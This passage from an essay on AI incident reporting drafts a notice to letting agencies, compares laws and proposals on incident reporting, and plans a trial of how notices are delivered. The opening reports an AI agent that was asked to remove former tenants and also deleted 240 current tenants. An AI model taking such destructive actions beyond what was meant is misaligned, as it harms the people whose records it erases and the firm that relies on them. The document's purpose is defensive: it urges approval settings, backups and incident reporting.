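If an AI agent can change your tenant list, it may be able to delete current tenants, whichever software you use. One letting agency asked its agent to remove former tenants, and the agent also removed 240 people who still lived in their homes, because their original leases had expired. Today, you can look for "permissions" or "actions" in the agent's settings and either turn off deleting or require your approval for it. If you can't find the setting, you can ask your software company whether the agent can delete records without your approval and how to stop it, and disconnect the agent from the tenant list until you get an answer. This week, you can also save a copy of the list where the agent can't reach it and check that the copy opens. If records are already missing, you can stop the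 agent and ask the software company to restore them and keep the logs.

The notice doesn't mention the model, so it will still apply after the vendor installs a new one. It includes a sentence explaining the expired leases so that a reader can recognise her own records. It also covers what to do if the setting doesn't exist. A version for one product could be even shorter because it could name the menu.

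| Law or proposal | Steps it would help with in the case of the 240 tenants |
|---|---|
| AI Act, SB 53 and RAISE Act | None |
| Moran's bill | None |
| Security incidents first (McGregor) | None until governments add accidents |
| H.R. 9333 | Writing the account, and perhaps releasing it |
| Warner's bill | Finding the cause, writing the account, and releasing it if NIST selects the case |
| Hybrid reporting (Dixon and Frase) | Writing the account, and releasing it if the recipient publishes |
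| Reports from several groups (Wei and Heim) | Noticing the failure and finding the cause, since each group knows something different |
| Logs, documentation and tool information (Ezell and colleagues) | Finding the cause and writing the account |
| Reporting form (Sidhu and colleagues) | Writing the account |
| The sample notice | Changing what the next firm does, if the notice arrives |

Current laws and proposals mostly focus on finding the causes of failures and writing accounts of them. None provides a way to warn a firm that isn't looking for warnings.

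### Testing whether a notice works

A vendor could test fairly cheaply which way of delivering a notice works best. Suppose a property software company has 2,000 small customers whose AI agents can delete records without approval. The company randomly divides them into four groups of 500. One group gets the notice by email from the vendor, and another gets the same notice from its trade association. A third gets a general warning that AI projects often fail, with no instructions. The last group gets nothing for 60 days and then receives the notice.

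After 60 days, the vendor uses its own records, rather than owners' memories, to count how many firms in each group have turned on approval or turned off deletion. Because the messages were assigned at random, a large difference between the groups would almost certainly be due to the messages.

The groups need to be big enough. If *p*₁ is the share of firms that change the setting without a notice and *p*₂ the share that change it with one, each group needs roughly

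*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

firms. The 7.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% level of significance. If 5% of firms would change the setting anyway and the notice raises this to 10%, each group needs about 430 firms, so 500 is enough.

Measuring accidents instead of settings would require too many firms. Suppose, as in the earlier insurance example, that an agency has a 2% chance of losing its records each year and that approvals halve it. A notice that persuades an extra 5% of firms to require approvals would lower the average risk from 1.95% to 1.9%. Detecting that change would take about 1.2 million firms in each group. The trial can therefore show whether notices change settings, but showing that safer settings prevent accidents requires other evidence.

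Accountants would be harder to include, because an accountant who received the notice for one client would probably mention it to others, including some in the control group. The researchers would have to assign whole accountancy practices to each group, which would require more firms.

The trial also raises an ethical objection, because a vendor that knows its agent can wipe a customer's records should change the default for everyone instead of experimenting with emails. The trial makes more sense for a trade association whose members use many products, some from vendors that haven't acted. The association couldn't see the settings itself, but it could ask each member for a screenshot.

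Six months later, the researchers could check whether the setting was still in place and ask each owner whom her agent can email, which the notice doesn't mention. If owners who received the notice were more likely to know, they would have learned something about agents in general that they could use with the next product they buy.
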